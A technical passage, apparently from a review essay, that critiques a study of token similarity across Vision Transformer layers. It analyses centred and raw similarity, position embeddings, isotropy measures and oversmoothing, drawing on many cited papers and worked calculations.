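The bird and the long tokens are cases of the same effect. Write each centred token as its norm times its direction, cᵢ = rᵢuᵢ, and let r̄ and ū be the averages of the norms and of the unit vectors. The average of rᵢuᵢ is zero. Any average of products equals the product of the averages plus a covariance, so

0 = r̄ū + Cov(r, u), and therefore ū = −Cov(r, u)/r̄

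Centred similarity is (N R² − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of tokens and R is the length of ū, the mean of the centred tokens after each is scaled to length 1. Before scaling, the centred tokens sum to zero, so only a link between their lengths and directions can raise the similarity. This happens when a few long tokens on one side of the mean balance many short ones on the other. Scaling every token to length 1 removes that balance, and ū then points towards the side with more tokens.

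One can also work out how unequal the norms must be to produce a given value. Let v be the standard deviation of the centred norms divided by their average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

R² ≤ v²/(1 + v²)

| Variation in centred norms (v) | Highest possible centred similarity, 196 tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.005 |
| 5% | −0.003 |
| 10% | 0.005 |
| 30% | 0.078 |
| 50% | 0.196 |

The image in which the bird covers a quarter of the patches reaches this limit exactly, with v² = 1/3 and R² = 1/4. Most images will stay well below it, because their norms vary for reasons unrelated to direction. The inequality is more useful for finding the minimum variation in norms that a given similarity requires. An image with a centred similarity of 0.119, the highest average that Krishna Kumar reports for any layer, must have centred norms that vary by at least 38% of their mean (our calculation).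 A rise of that size therefore shows that the norms have become unequal, but not whether the cause is a small object, a few long tokens or something else.

### Measures to report alongside it

Even together, raw and centred similarity can fail to distinguish an image with groups of tokens from one without, as two more invented images show. In image A, which has no groups, each of the 196 tokens is the sum of a unit vector shared by all of them and its own vector of length 2, perpendicular to everything else. In image B, 49 tokens share one unit vector, the other 147 share a perpendicular unit vector, and each token adds its own vector of length √2, perpendicular to everything else. Image B represents the bird covering a quarter of the image, except that every patch now differs from its neighbours.

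| Measure (our calculations) | Image A, no groups | Image B, two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Raw similarity | 0.200 | 0.208 |
| Centred similarity | −0.005 | −0.004 |
| Standard deviation of the centred cosines | 0 | 0.13 |
| Share of variance in the strongest direction | 0.5% | 16% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the variance | 176 | 172 |
| Effective number of directions, D | 195 | 33 |

Neither raw nor centred average similarity usefully distinguishes the two images. Both images also give values similar to those Krishna Kumar reports for many early blocks, around 0.2 for raw similarity and −0.004 for centred similarity. Such values can therefore occur whether or not the patches have already formed groups by content.

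The standard deviation of the centred cosines does separate the two images. In image A, all pairs have the same cosine. In image B, the average is 0.36 within the smaller group, 0.05 within the larger one and −0.15 across groups, and these differences cancel in the overall mean. Abrahao recommends the spread of the cosines for this reason. The spread needs a baseline, because even random directions in d dimensions give cosines with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, which is 0.051 for a small ViT, 0.036 for a base model and 0.031 for a large one. Godey and colleagues also show that the spread narrows as the dimension grows, and suggest that isotropy measures should account for this.

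Tokens can have a large spread without forming separate groups, for example when they vary smoothly along one strong direction, such as from the top of the image to the bottom. To test for groups, Abrahao generates random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the real data and analyses them the same way. In Abrahao's language-model data, the variance within clusters was far smaller than it was after shuffling the cluster labels. Gaussian points, which have no categories, reproduced 57% to 92% of the ratio between these two variances, so the ratio is weaker evidence of real categories than it had looked.

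Effective rank measures how many directions the tokens use. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) defines it as the smallest number of singular directions that together hold a chosen share of the variance, divided by the smaller of N and d to make layers of different widths comparable. Singular directions are perpendicular axes ordered by how much the data vary along them. A low effective rank at the end of the network would mean that different tokens have collapsed into a narrow subspace. The result depends on the chosen share. At 90%, the two invented images need nearly the same number of directions, because one strong direction among almost 200 barely changes the count.

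The last row of the table avoids a threshold. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the singular directions, then

D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

This equals k if the variance is spread evenly over k directions. IsoScore, which Rudman and colleagues propose in place of the average cosine, is also based on D. Its seven-step algorithm simplifies to (D − 1)/(d − 1) for vectors with d entries (our derivation), so the score is 0 when all the variance lies along one line and 1 when it is equal in every direction.

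IsoScore is hard to use on single images because there are fewer patches than dimensions. Rudman and Eickhoff show that it systematically underestimates isotropy when the sample is small relative to the number of dimensions. After centring, 196 tokens can span at most 195 directions, so the highest possible IsoScore is 0.51 for a small ViT, 0.25 for a base model and 0.19 for a large one (our calculation). A wider model would therefore look less isotropic even if its tokens were spread as evenly as possible. Rudman and Eickhoff propose shrinkage, which blends the covariance of the small sample with a more stable one from a much larger set of tokens. This makes sense for estimating how a model's tokens vary in general. For the differences between patches of one image, the 196 tokens are the whole population, and it is simpler to report D or D/195.

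A higher D is not necessarily better. Patches of the same object may well need similar tokens, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) notes that full isotropy is not always compatible with clustered representations. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned three language models with a penalty that could raise or lower isotropy, and performance improved on most tasks when they lowered isotropy.

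These measures require no labels or training. The norms, the cosines and the variances λ can all be computed from a 196 × 196 table of dot products between an image's centred tokens. Computing the spread requires every pair, because the shortcut through R gives only the mean.

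## The early drop and the flat middle

Krishna Kumar's curve begins with a fall in similarity when the model adds position embeddings to the patch tokens. Centred similarity then stays near zero through a long stretch of blocks. Krishna Kumar interprets the fall as a functional step that separates the tokens, and the flat stretch as where the model extracts features. Both interpretations may be partly right, but they need evidence beyond the curve itself.

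### The size of the drop

Krishna Kumar reports these values at the input and after the first few blocks:

| Measurement | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, before position embeddings | 0.325 | 0.540 | 0.295 |
| Raw, with position embeddings | 0.191 | 0.210 | 0.059 |
| Raw, after block 0 | 0.437 | 0.489 | 0.090 |
| Raw, after block 2 | 0.227 | 0.209 | 0.108 |
| Centred, before position embeddings | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
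| Centred, with position embeddings | −0.002 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Centred, after block 0 | 0.001 | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Centred, after block 2 | −0.004 | −0.004 | −0.004 |

The position embeddings must cause the first drop, since nothing else changes between the two measurements. To explain its size, Krishna Kumar computes the ratio of the position embeddings' norm to the average norm of the patch tokens before the addition. The ratio is 0.693 for ViT-S, 1.204 for ViT-B and 1.693 for ViT-L, so in the large model the position embedding has a much larger norm than the token it is added to.

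The ratio rises with model size. From ViT-S to ViT-B, it rises mainly because the patch tokens are shorter (7.9 against 11.7), and from ViT-B to ViT-L because the position embeddings are twice as long (20.1 against 9.5). With only one checkpoint per size, we can't tell whether model size causes these differences.

The ratio does predict the drop in raw similarity quite well. Suppose all patch tokens of an image have length 1 and raw similarity S, and all position embeddings have length ρ, average to zero and are unrelated to the patch content. Adding them leaves the average dot product between two different tokens almost unchanged, but it raises the squared length of each token from 1 to 1 + ρ². Raw similarity therefore becomes

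S/(1 + ρ²)

| Model | ρ | Raw similarity before | Predicted after (our calculation) | Measured after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.220 | 0.191 |
| ViT-B | 1.204 | 0.540 | 0.220 | 0.210 |
| ViT-L | 1.693 | 0.295 | 0.076 | 0.059 |

The measured values are slightly lower than predicted, perhaps because real patch tokens differ in length, which lowers the average further. (The study's formula does not specify how it turns 196 position embeddings into one norm. The close match suggests that it uses the average norm of a single embedding.)

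Adding 196 random vectors of the same length as the position embeddings would lower raw similarity by about as much, because this calculation doesn't depend on the vectors encoding positions. The drop therefore reflects how long the position embeddings are relative to the patch tokens, and we can learn little from it about what the embeddings do.

### Why the drop seems to saturate

Centred similarity ends at −0.005 in both ViT-B and ViT-L, although the ratio is much higher in ViT-L, because −0.005 is the lowest possible value for 196 tokens. Krishna Kumar suggests instead that the effect saturates because the position embeddings have reached "maximal differentiation", but raw similarity does not level off. It falls to 59% of its earlier value in ViT-S, 39% in ViT-B and 20% in ViT-L.

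Centred similarity can also reach the floor while the patches keep what they had in common. In the earlier image, where a bird covers a quarter of the patches, it is 0.246. If we add to each patch a position embedding 1.204 times as long as its token, as in ViT-B, and these embeddings are perpendicular to one another and to the bird and sky tokens, centred similarity falls to −0.003 (our calculation).

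The bird patches still share exactly the same component as before, but the position embeddings add the same amount to every centred token's squared length. The centred bird tokens are now only about 28% longer than the centred sky tokens, instead of three times as long.

At this point the centred profile mostly measures the position embeddings. Under the assumptions above, we calculate that they make up about 42% of the centred tokens' squared length in ViT-S, 76% in ViT-B and 80% in ViT-L. They are the same for every image, so a low value here is not evidence about image content.

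### Block 0 lifts raw similarity again

The two measures give different results from this point. Raw similarity rises from 0.191 to 0.437 in block 0 of ViT-S, well above its value before the model added the position embeddings. In ViT-B it rises from 0.210 to 0.489, recovering about 85% of the earlier drop. Raw similarity then falls again in blocks 1 and 2. In ViT-L it climbs slowly from 0.059 to 0.209 by block 6, without an early spike.

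Centred similarity barely changes in block 0, so the rise in raw similarity in ViT-S and ViT-B comes almost entirely from a component that all patches of an image share. The raw curve falls, rises and falls again in two of the three models. The single early "decorrelation event" that Krishna Kumar describes therefore fits the centred curve but not the raw one, regardless of whether attention or the feed-forward network adds the shared component.

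Block 0 also reworks the position signal, at least in some models. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the patches of each image while leaving the position embeddings in order, then copied the output of one component at a time from a normal run into the shuffled run. In a supervised ViT-B, copying the output of block 0's feed-forward network restored 80% to 83% of the spatial structure that shuffling had removed from the final block. Copying that network's output from a different image worked equally well, so the output carried position rather than image content. The centred profile of ViT-B changes by only 0.005 at this block, even though the operation is substantial.

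### Rescaling the position embeddings

Krishna Kumar's main evidence that the drop matters comes from multiplying a trained model's position embeddings by a factor α at test time and measuring ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy is near chance at α = 0, peaks near α = 1 and falls when α is larger. Krishna Kumar concludes that the drop plays an important functional role and that performance depends on "well-calibrated initial decorrelation".

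The trouble is that changing α simultaneously changes how similar the tokens are, how strongly they encode position, and how closely they resemble the tokens on which the later blocks trained. Those blocks adapted to position embeddings of a particular length, so we should expect a peak near α = 1 whatever the embeddings are for. Rescaling many other learned parts of the network would probably produce a similar peak.

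Above α = 1, accuracy does not keep rising as tokens become less similar. Doubling the position embeddings of ViT-B would lower its raw similarity further, to about 0.08 by the formula above, yet accuracy falls when the embeddings become too strong. The model may need a particular amount of separation between tokens, or accuracy may peak at the trained setting only because other settings don't match what the model was trained on. The accuracy curve can't distinguish between these explanations.

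Krishna Kumar also suggests that ViT-L's ratio of 1.693 approaches the range in which position embeddings are too strong. This doesn't follow from the experiment, because ViT-L has that ratio at α = 1, where its accuracy peaks. ViT-B reaches the same ratio only when α is raised to 1.41, and the resulting loss of accuracy applies to a model trained with a ratio of 1.204.

A model can also lose accuracy without losing the information in question. Mannes and colleagues tested a ViT-B that receives position through both added embeddings and rotary encoding, which rotates the attention queries and keys in every block by angles that depend on a patch's row and column. When they switched the rotations off, a linear probe at block 4 still identified a patch's exact position 88.6% of the time, slightly more often than in the intact model, but the model's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%.

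### Separating decorrelation from position

A better test is to shuffle the position embeddings among the patches, which destroys the position information but keeps the decorrelation. The model still adds the same set of vectors, so the image mean does not change, and the average similarity should hardly change because only the pairing of patches and embeddings differs. If separating the tokens were what mattered, accuracy should stay about the same.

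It does not, as Mannes and colleagues found with four base-sized models:

| Model | Intact | Embeddings removed | Embeddings shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 81.2% | 24.9% | 28.5% |
| AugReg, ImageNet only | 78.6% | 28.3% | 29.7% |
| SAM, ImageNet only | 81.0% | 40.0% | 23.1% |
| DeiT-III | 84.6% | 23.5% | 32.1% |

AugReg uses strong data augmentation and regularisation, and SAM is sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimisation method. Shuffling the position embeddings lowers accuracy by 49 to 58 points. Shuffled embeddings are at most 9 points better than no position embeddings, and in the SAM model they are 17 points worse. Separating the tokens therefore helps these models little when the positions are wrong.

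These models still reached between 24% and 40% accuracy after their position embeddings were removed. That is far above the 0.1% expected by chance and seems to conflict with the near-chance result in the 2025 study. The difference may come from different checkpoints or from different treatment of the [CLS] token, which has its own position embedding. Krishna Kumar gives the result only as a plot, so it is hard to say more.

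Like rescaling, shuffling has the weakness of giving the model an input it never saw in training. Mannes and colleagues addressed this with a narrower intervention. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the tokens entering block 2. This network rewrites each token as a combination of a few learned features. About 20 of its 3,840 features encoded position, and most of those responded to a band of one or two rows or columns. The researchers could then edit these features without changing the rest of the token.

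Swapping the position features with those of the same patch in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Swapping them between patches of the same image lowered it by 24 to 31 points more. Both edits insert features from real tokens, and they differ mainly in whether the features still match the patch's location. Zeroing the position features lowered accuracy by 14 to 19 points more than zeroing other, equally active features. The rescaling experiment lacks this kind of control.

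Stereo matching supports the same conclusion. In *Geometry without Position?*, Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026) matched patches between two views of a scene by the similarity of their tokens. For DINOv2, the average error was 12.6 with the normal position embeddings and 38.1 without any. It rose to 65.3 when they shuffled the embeddings differently in the two views, but fell to 9.9 when they used the same shuffle in both. The four conditions ranked in the same order for all seven models with added position embeddings. Matching depended on whether corresponding patches received consistent embeddings. Separating the tokens within each view was not enough, since the embeddings do that in every condition except removal, including those with the lowest and highest errors.

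### Models that never had the drop

All these tests modify a trained model, so they don't show whether a model trained without the drop would need it. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) includes a ViT-B trained without labels or position embeddings for 300 epochs. A linear probe on this model reached 74.9%, against 76.1% with learned position embeddings and 76.5% with fixed ones. This gap of less than two points is much smaller than the 41 to 61 points that the four models in the table lose when their embeddings are removed after training. The comparison is rough because the training methods differ, but most of the loss at test time probably comes from the mismatch between training and testing.

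Rotary models offer a closer comparison, because they have position information but add nothing to the tokens at the input, so the input drop cannot occur in them. Mannes and colleagues compared DeiT-III with a rotary ViT-B trained with the same recipe, and the models reached 84.58% and 84.64% accuracy, respectively, on the same 5,000 images. Switching off all rotations cut the rotary model's accuracy to 38.84%. Position thus matters a great deal in both models, but only DeiT-III has the early drop. The rotary model may still separate its tokens in later blocks, so its similarity profile would be worth measuring. The question also matters in practice, since *What DINO saw* (2026) notes that DINOv3 has switched to rotary encoding from the learned embeddings of DINO and DINOv2.

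It is also possible to train a model with added embeddings that carry no information about location. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, did this with small ViTs on 100 ImageNet classes by shuffling the patches afresh at every training step. Each patch still received a position embedding, but never reliably the one for its location. These models lost a much larger share of their accuracy under heavy JPEG compression than models with consistent positions, and so did models with no position embeddings. Here nobody changed the embeddings after training, so mismatch is not the explanation. (Training could have shrunk the useless embeddings, which would weaken the separation too.)

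These results support Krishna Kumar's view that the position embeddings are important to models trained with them, but not the further claim that they are important because they make tokens less similar. The early drop looks like a side effect of one way of giving the model position information.

### The flat middle as a working space

After the first block or two, centred similarity hardly changes. It stays between −0.004 and −0.003 in blocks 1 to 4 of ViT-S and ViT-B, and at −0.004 in blocks 0 to 8 of ViT-L. Krishna Kumar argues that this flat stretch is a "working space" for feature extraction rather than stagnation, and that deeper models have more room to refine features before combining them.

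The first half of this claim is probably right, but the flat curve is not evidence for it, because centred similarity can stay near the floor whether or not the middle blocks change the tokens.

Other measurements in the same study show that these blocks still change the representation. In ViT-L, the accuracy of a linear probe rises from 2.12% after block 0 to 39.80% after block 11, while centred similarity moves only from −0.004 to 0.005. After block 8, the probe already reaches 28.94%, but centred similarity as printed is still −0.004.

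The profile covers only patch tokens, but the probe reads the [CLS] token, which could keep gathering information from patch tokens that stay the same. The probe's results therefore don't establish whether the patch tokens change during the flat stretch. Krishna Kumar also trained linear decoders to reconstruct each patch's original embedding from its token alone. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting zeros. In ViT-L the score falls from 0.898 after block 0 to 0.532 after block 8 and 0.392 after block 11, so the patch tokens change steadily throughout the flat stretch.

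Raw similarity reflects some of this. In ViT-L it rises from 0.090 at block 0 to 0.202 at block 8, so the component shared by all patches of an image, which centring removes, grows considerably.

The individual cosines can also change a great deal without moving their average. Mannes's spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC) is the rank correlation between the cosine of each pair of patches and how close the two patches are in the image. It uses the same kind of cosines as a similarity profile, but it depends on which patches are similar. It is near 1 if closer patches are consistently more similar, and near 0 if distance makes no difference. Neighbouring patches often look alike, and even untrained networks without position embeddings scored 0.57 to 0.64, so isolating the effect of position requires shuffling the patch contents. Measured this way in DeiT-III, SSDC is 0.57 at the entrance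 to block 0, rises to 0.84 at blocks 5 and 6, and falls to 0.38 at block 11.

### What changes in the middle blocks

In these blocks of a supervised ViT, the tokens seem to gradually lose precise information about where a patch is and become more useful for working out what the image shows.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two with a version of the four-part split described earlier, using averages over 5,000 ImageNet images. It counts the image part and the remainder together as content.

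As a check, the study trained linear probes to predict a patch's position. On the full tokens, their accuracy was almost perfect in early layers and fell to about 20% in the deepest ones. On the content part, it stayed at chance. This second result is weaker evidence of a clean separation than it looks, because the content part averages to zero at every position by construction. A linear probe can't beat chance on the data used to compute these averages unless they differ between positions. Position could still affect the content part in other ways, for example by making it more variable at the edges of images.

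How quickly position information fades depends heavily on training. Mannes and colleagues trained similar probes on four ViT-B models with the same architecture. They again shuffled the patch contents so that the probes couldn't infer a position from what usually appears there. With 196 positions, chance accuracy is 0.5%.

| Model | Entering block 2 | Block 4 | Block 6 | Block 8 | Block 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
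| Supervised, ImageNet-21k then ImageNet | 100.0% | 95.1% | 44.7% | 26.8% | 8.1% |
| AugReg | 99.9% | 99.0% | 86.3% | 66.9% | 35.3% |
| DINO (trained without labels) | 96.6% | 90.1% | 79.7% | 72.9% | 68.8% |
| SAM | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 94.4% | 91.3% |

The position part also changes shape. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition* plots its three strongest directions and finds that in a supervised ViT-B the grid of positions collapses almost to a line by layer 5, whereas in DINOv2 it remains a recognisable two-dimensional sheet at every depth. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) similarly finds that position information in a DINO model starts out spread over many dimensions and ends up in about two. The collapse in the supervised model is judged from plots, without a measurement of how much variance lies outside the line. The probe result of 44.7% at block 6 of a comparable model suggests that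 a fair amount of position information remains there.

The evidence on content is less consistent. In the supervised ViT-B, the content parts of early and late layers are highly correlated, and the decomposition study concludes that the model mostly refines local features instead of building up a wider context. However, skip connections probably account for part of this correlation. In DINOv2, content changes steadily with depth, though a persistent position signal partly hides this change in the full tokens. The study's attention analysis also shows that interactions involving content account for most of the match between queries and keys in both models, particularly in deeper layers, so the middle blocks do more than carry position information forward.

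In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) studied how the layers of a supervised ViT with 304 million parameters, about the size of ViT-L, arrange whole images. In early layers, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbours shared a simple property with it, such as colour warmth, edge density or texture, compared with 15.2% for a random arrangement. That share fell considerably in later layers. For a photograph of a dog on grass, the early neighbours were mostly images with green backgrounds, the middle ones were four-legged animals and the late ones were dogs, often of the same breed. The change from layer to layer was gradual. This fits the idea of a working space much better than anything in the similarity profile does.

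The fading of position might also help explain why the flat stretch ends. Position embeddings of similar length keep the centred tokens similar in length, which holds centred similarity near the floor. As the embeddings lose influence, differences in length between, say, object and background patches could raise it. In Krishna Kumar's ViT-B, centred similarity leaves the floor between blocks 4 and 6, about where the supervised model in the table above loses most of its position information. This is our speculation, and the two models are probably different checkpoints. If Krishna Kumar's ViT-B keeps position for as long as the AugReg model does, the timing doesn't match. Subtracting the average token at each position before computing centred similarity would test the idea. If position holds the curve down, the flat stretch should become shorter or disappear.

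## The late rise

Krishna Kumar describes the late rise, or Climb, as a rapid return of similarity over roughly the last three to four layers, and interprets it as the network forming its classifier. The study's tables show this rise in raw similarity in all three models, but centred similarity, the measure behind the three-phase description, behaves differently.

### Where the two curves part

The table shows both measures for the last six blocks, which are blocks 6 to 11 in ViT-S and ViT-B and blocks 18 to 23 in ViT-L.

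| Block, counted from the end | Raw, S | Raw, B | Raw, L | Centred, S | Centred, B | Centred, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.242 | 0.238 | 0.252 | 0.084 | 0.014 | 0.058 |
| Fifth | 0.230 | 0.232 | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.012 | 0.060 |
| Fourth | 0.247 | 0.254 | 0.303 | 0.048 | 0.011 | 0.105 |
| Third | 0.323 | 0.308 | 0.345 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.119 |
| Second | 0.410 | 0.462 | 0.383 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.109 |
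| Last | 0.517 | 0.686 | 0.481 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.111 |

Raw similarity more than doubles between block 8 and the last block in ViT-S and ViT-B, and nearly doubles from block 18 onwards in ViT-L. Over the same blocks, centred similarity falls from 0.048 to 0.012 in ViT-S and from 0.011 to 0.005 in ViT-B. Only ViT-L ends with high centred similarity, although it falls slightly after block 21.

The centred curves do rise, but at other depths. In ViT-S, centred similarity jumps from 0.001 to 0.084 at block 6, while raw similarity falls from 0.260 to 0.242. In ViT-L, centred similarity climbs from 0.005 at block 11 to 0.057 at block 15, while raw similarity stays close to 0.20. The two measures therefore seem to reflect different changes. A few very long tokens are one possible cause of the climb in ViT-L.

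Krishna Kumar's own count of the flat layers conflicts with a late rise in ViT-B. Krishna Kumar defines the Plateau as the longest run of layers with centred similarity below a near-zero threshold, and reports lengths of 6 layers in ViT-S, 12 in ViT-B and 14 in ViT-L. We infer that a threshold of 0.05 reproduces all three lengths. ViT-B has only 12 blocks, so its Plateau covers the whole network and no layers remain for a Climb.

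The rise that the three models share thus appears in the raw curve, and other work has found something similar. Joseph, Agrawal and colleagues report in *On the Information Geometry of Vision Transformers* that the average correlation between tokens follows a U shape across the blocks of ViTs pretrained for classification. *Seeing without Looking* divided the patches of each image into a 4 × 4 grid of regions and tracked similarity within and between regions in the image encoder of a vision-language model. Similarity between regions rose with depth until it approached the similarity within them.

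But the rise does not occur in every model. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, Zhang and Papyan (2026) trained a standard ViT-B on ImageNet with the DeiT-3 recipe, and its raw similarity stayed low at every layer.

### A growing mean or shrinking differences

When tokens have similar lengths, their raw similarity is roughly the fraction of their squared length that comes from the image mean. Over the late rise, this fraction therefore grows from about a quarter to roughly half in ViT-S and ViT-L, and to more than two thirds in ViT-B.

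The share can grow because the image mean gets longer or because the differences between tokens shrink. Suppose the mean has a squared length of 1 and the centred tokens have an average squared length of 3, which gives a raw similarity of about 0.25. Raising the mean's squared length to 6.6 brings raw similarity to about 0.69, and so does cutting the centred tokens' average to 0.45. The first change preserves everything that set each patch apart from the others, while the second removes most of it. Raw similarity is the same in both cases because cosines ignore length.

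Centred similarity doesn't distinguish these cases either. Shrinking all centred tokens by the same factor leaves their directions unchanged, so their cosines stay the same even when the original tokens have become almost identical. The low final values in ViT-S and ViT-B are therefore not evidence that the patches have stayed distinct.

To settle the question, one can report the squared length of the image mean and the average squared length of the centred tokens separately at each block. Krishna Kumar gives token norms only for the input.

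### How attention makes tokens alike

The most common explanation for rising similarity is oversmoothing, the tendency of a deep network to make its tokens more and more alike. Attention averages tokens, and repeated averaging evens out their differences.

Suppose there are two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each gives a weight of 0.7 to itself and 0.3 to the other. One attention step turns them into (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Their mean is still (0.5, 0.5), but the difference between them shrinks to 0.4 times its original size. After three such steps, about 6% of the original difference remains.

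A real block also multiplies the average by learned weights and adds the result to the old token. In the simplest version, the learned weights are a single number h:

new token = old token + h × (weighted average)

This multiplies the mean by 1 + h and the difference by 1 + 0.4h. When the update is repeated, the component whose factor has the larger absolute value eventually dominates, as the table shows for the same two tokens.

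| Update (our calculations) | Mean multiplied by | Difference multiplied by | Cosine after one step | Cosine after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 1 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| With skip connection, h = 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| With skip connection, h = −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.44 | −0.89 |

With h = 1, the difference between the tokens grows in absolute terms, but the mean grows faster, so the tokens still become more similar. With a negative h, attention makes them less similar.

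### Oversmoothing as a defect

Researchers first studied this effect as a fault that kept ViTs from benefiting from more layers. Gong and colleagues measured the average absolute cosine between patch tokens in a 24-layer DeiT-Base on 10,000 images. It increased with depth and exceeded 0.7 after the last layer, while a ResNet-50 showed no clear increase. The 24-layer model was no more accurate than the 12-layer version; both reached 82.1%.

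They then trained the models with three additional losses. One penalises similarity among the final patch tokens. Another pulls each final token towards its own first-layer version and away from those of other patches. For the third, they combined patches from two images and trained each patch token to predict the label of its source image. Together, these losses raised the 24-layer model to 83.3% and the 12-layer model to 82.9%, and brought final similarity down to about the level of ResNet-50. These gains may not come from lower similarity alone, because the third loss also gives every patch a label to learn from.

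At about the same time, in 2021, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas published a proof that stacked attention layers lose rank doubly exponentially with depth, meaning that the exponent in the rate of decay itself grows exponentially. The rank of a set of tokens is the number of independent directions they span, so at rank one all tokens are multiples of a single vector. The result applies to networks without skip connections, layer normalisation or feed-forward steps. They also considered how skip connections counteract this loss of rank.

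Wang and colleagues specified which rank-one state attention tends towards. They treat the values of one vector entry across all patches as a signal. The mean is its zero-frequency part, and everything else counts as high frequency, even a slow change from one side of the image to the other. They prove that repeated multiplication by attention matrices is a low-pass filter that in the limit preserves only the mean. (They also suggest that the proof by Dong and colleagues may be incomplete in its assumptions.)

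Their theorem on the speed of this process is weaker. It bounds how much of the high-frequency part survives one attention step by

‖W_V‖ × √(n e^(2α)/(e^(2α) + n − 1))

where n is the number of tokens, α is the largest absolute attention score before the softmax, and ‖W_V‖ is the most by which the value weights can stretch a vector. The square root is never below 1 (our calculation). It equals 1 even at α = 0, where attention is perfectly uniform and in fact removes all differences at once. The bound therefore guarantees shrinkage only if the value weights themselves shrink vectors.

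With a skip connection, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees any shrinkage. Wang and colleagues still thought the mean would inevitably, if gradually, dominate the rest, because they thought the other parts of the block amplified all frequencies equally. Some newer papers, including *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer* (2025), still treat oversmoothing as a defect to correct.

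### Smoothing is not inevitable

The last row of the two-token table is a counterexample to that argument. A skip connection with a negative weight amplifies the difference between the two tokens more than their mean. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) develops this into a general theory for attention with a skip connection, assuming every layer uses the same attention matrix and weights.

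An eigenvector of a matrix is a pattern that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The largest eigenvalue of an attention matrix is 1, and its pattern gives every token the same value. If λ_A is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix and λ_H an eigenvalue of the combined value and output weights, each layer multiplies the corresponding component by

1 + λ_H λ_A

The component with the largest factor eventually dominates. If its λ_A is 1, all tokens converge to the same vector; otherwise they don't. In the two-token example, λ_A is 1 for the mean and 0.4 for the difference, and λ_H is h. The theory leaves out layer normalisation and feed-forward steps, and describes the limit of infinite depth.

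Dovonon and colleagues also measured pretrained models. Similarity rose with depth in several ordinary ImageNet classifiers (ViT-B, ViT-L and two DeiT models), which supports the older view. But a tiny ViT trained on the small images of CIFAR-100 became less smooth with depth, so smoothing is not a necessary result of the architecture.

Their breakdown by type of step is more informative about the cause:

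| Change in cosine similarity | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | +0.129 | +0.163 | +0.072 |
| Feed-forward | +0.258 | +0.005 | −0.058 |

The pattern in ViT-B and ViT-L is consistent with attention averaging the tokens. In ViT-S, the feed-forward step cannot mix tokens, yet it contributes twice as much as attention. These numbers don't establish what causes the rise in the last few blocks, because they cover the whole network and may come from different checkpoints than those in the 2025 study.

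Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, analyse a single attention step in language models and include normalisation. They let attention range from each token attending only to itself to each attending equally to itself and all earlier tokens. Let W be the combined value and output weights, β the strength of the skip connection, and B a matrix describing how tokens vary individually around what they share. If average dot products between tokens are positive, then spreading attention more widely has these effects on their estimate of the average cosine:

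- it raises similarity if β tr(BW) > 0;
- it lowers similarity if β tr(BW) + tr(BWᵀW) < 0.

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first condition holds when the weights tend to preserve the direction of the tokens' individual parts. The second requires the weights to reverse that direction without making the reversed part too large. In four trained language models, wider attention raised similarity in most heads, so smoothing is the usual case there.

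Training seems to matter for this too. *Part 1*, the opening post of a LessWrong series on attention theory, tests seven trained language models and finds that their tokens gather into clusters as depth increases. An untrained copy of one of the models shows no clustering. This is evidence that the architecture alone does not explain rising similarity, at least in language models.

### More smoothing can help

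Zhang and Papyan question whether smoothing is a defect. They replaced some attention heads with "Laplacian" heads, which pass on the difference between each token and the weighted average instead of the average itself. The learned weights can move each token towards its average by reversing the sign of this difference, so the model can directly control how much the tokens of an image differ.

With more Laplacian heads, raw similarity rose more steeply with depth, and every version with these heads was more accurate than the baseline. On ImageNet, the standard ViT-B averaged 81.45% accuracy over three training runs, compared with 82.73% when three of the 12 heads were replaced and 82.32% when all of them were. More smoothing therefore did not always improve accuracy.

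Gong and colleagues improved accuracy with methods that reduced token similarity, while Zhang and Papyan improved accuracy with a method that increased it. Both changed other things too, but high similarity in the final layer is by itself a poor indicator that a model wastes its last blocks.

### The last block as a pooling step

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, suggest why similarity should rise at the very end. They applied a ViT-B/16's [CLS] classifier, without retraining, to the final patch tokens one position at a time. It classified 75.75% of ImageNet validation images correctly on average across positions and 80.16% at the best position, compared with 84.20% from [CLS]. They conclude that the last block works like a learned average pooling that spreads the same information to all tokens.

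One proposed explanation is that the [CLS] token needs information from the whole image, and a block applies the same weights to the patch tokens as to [CLS]. The operation that collects information for [CLS] therefore does much the same for every patch token. The training loss doesn't penalise this, because the classifier ignores the last block's patch tokens.

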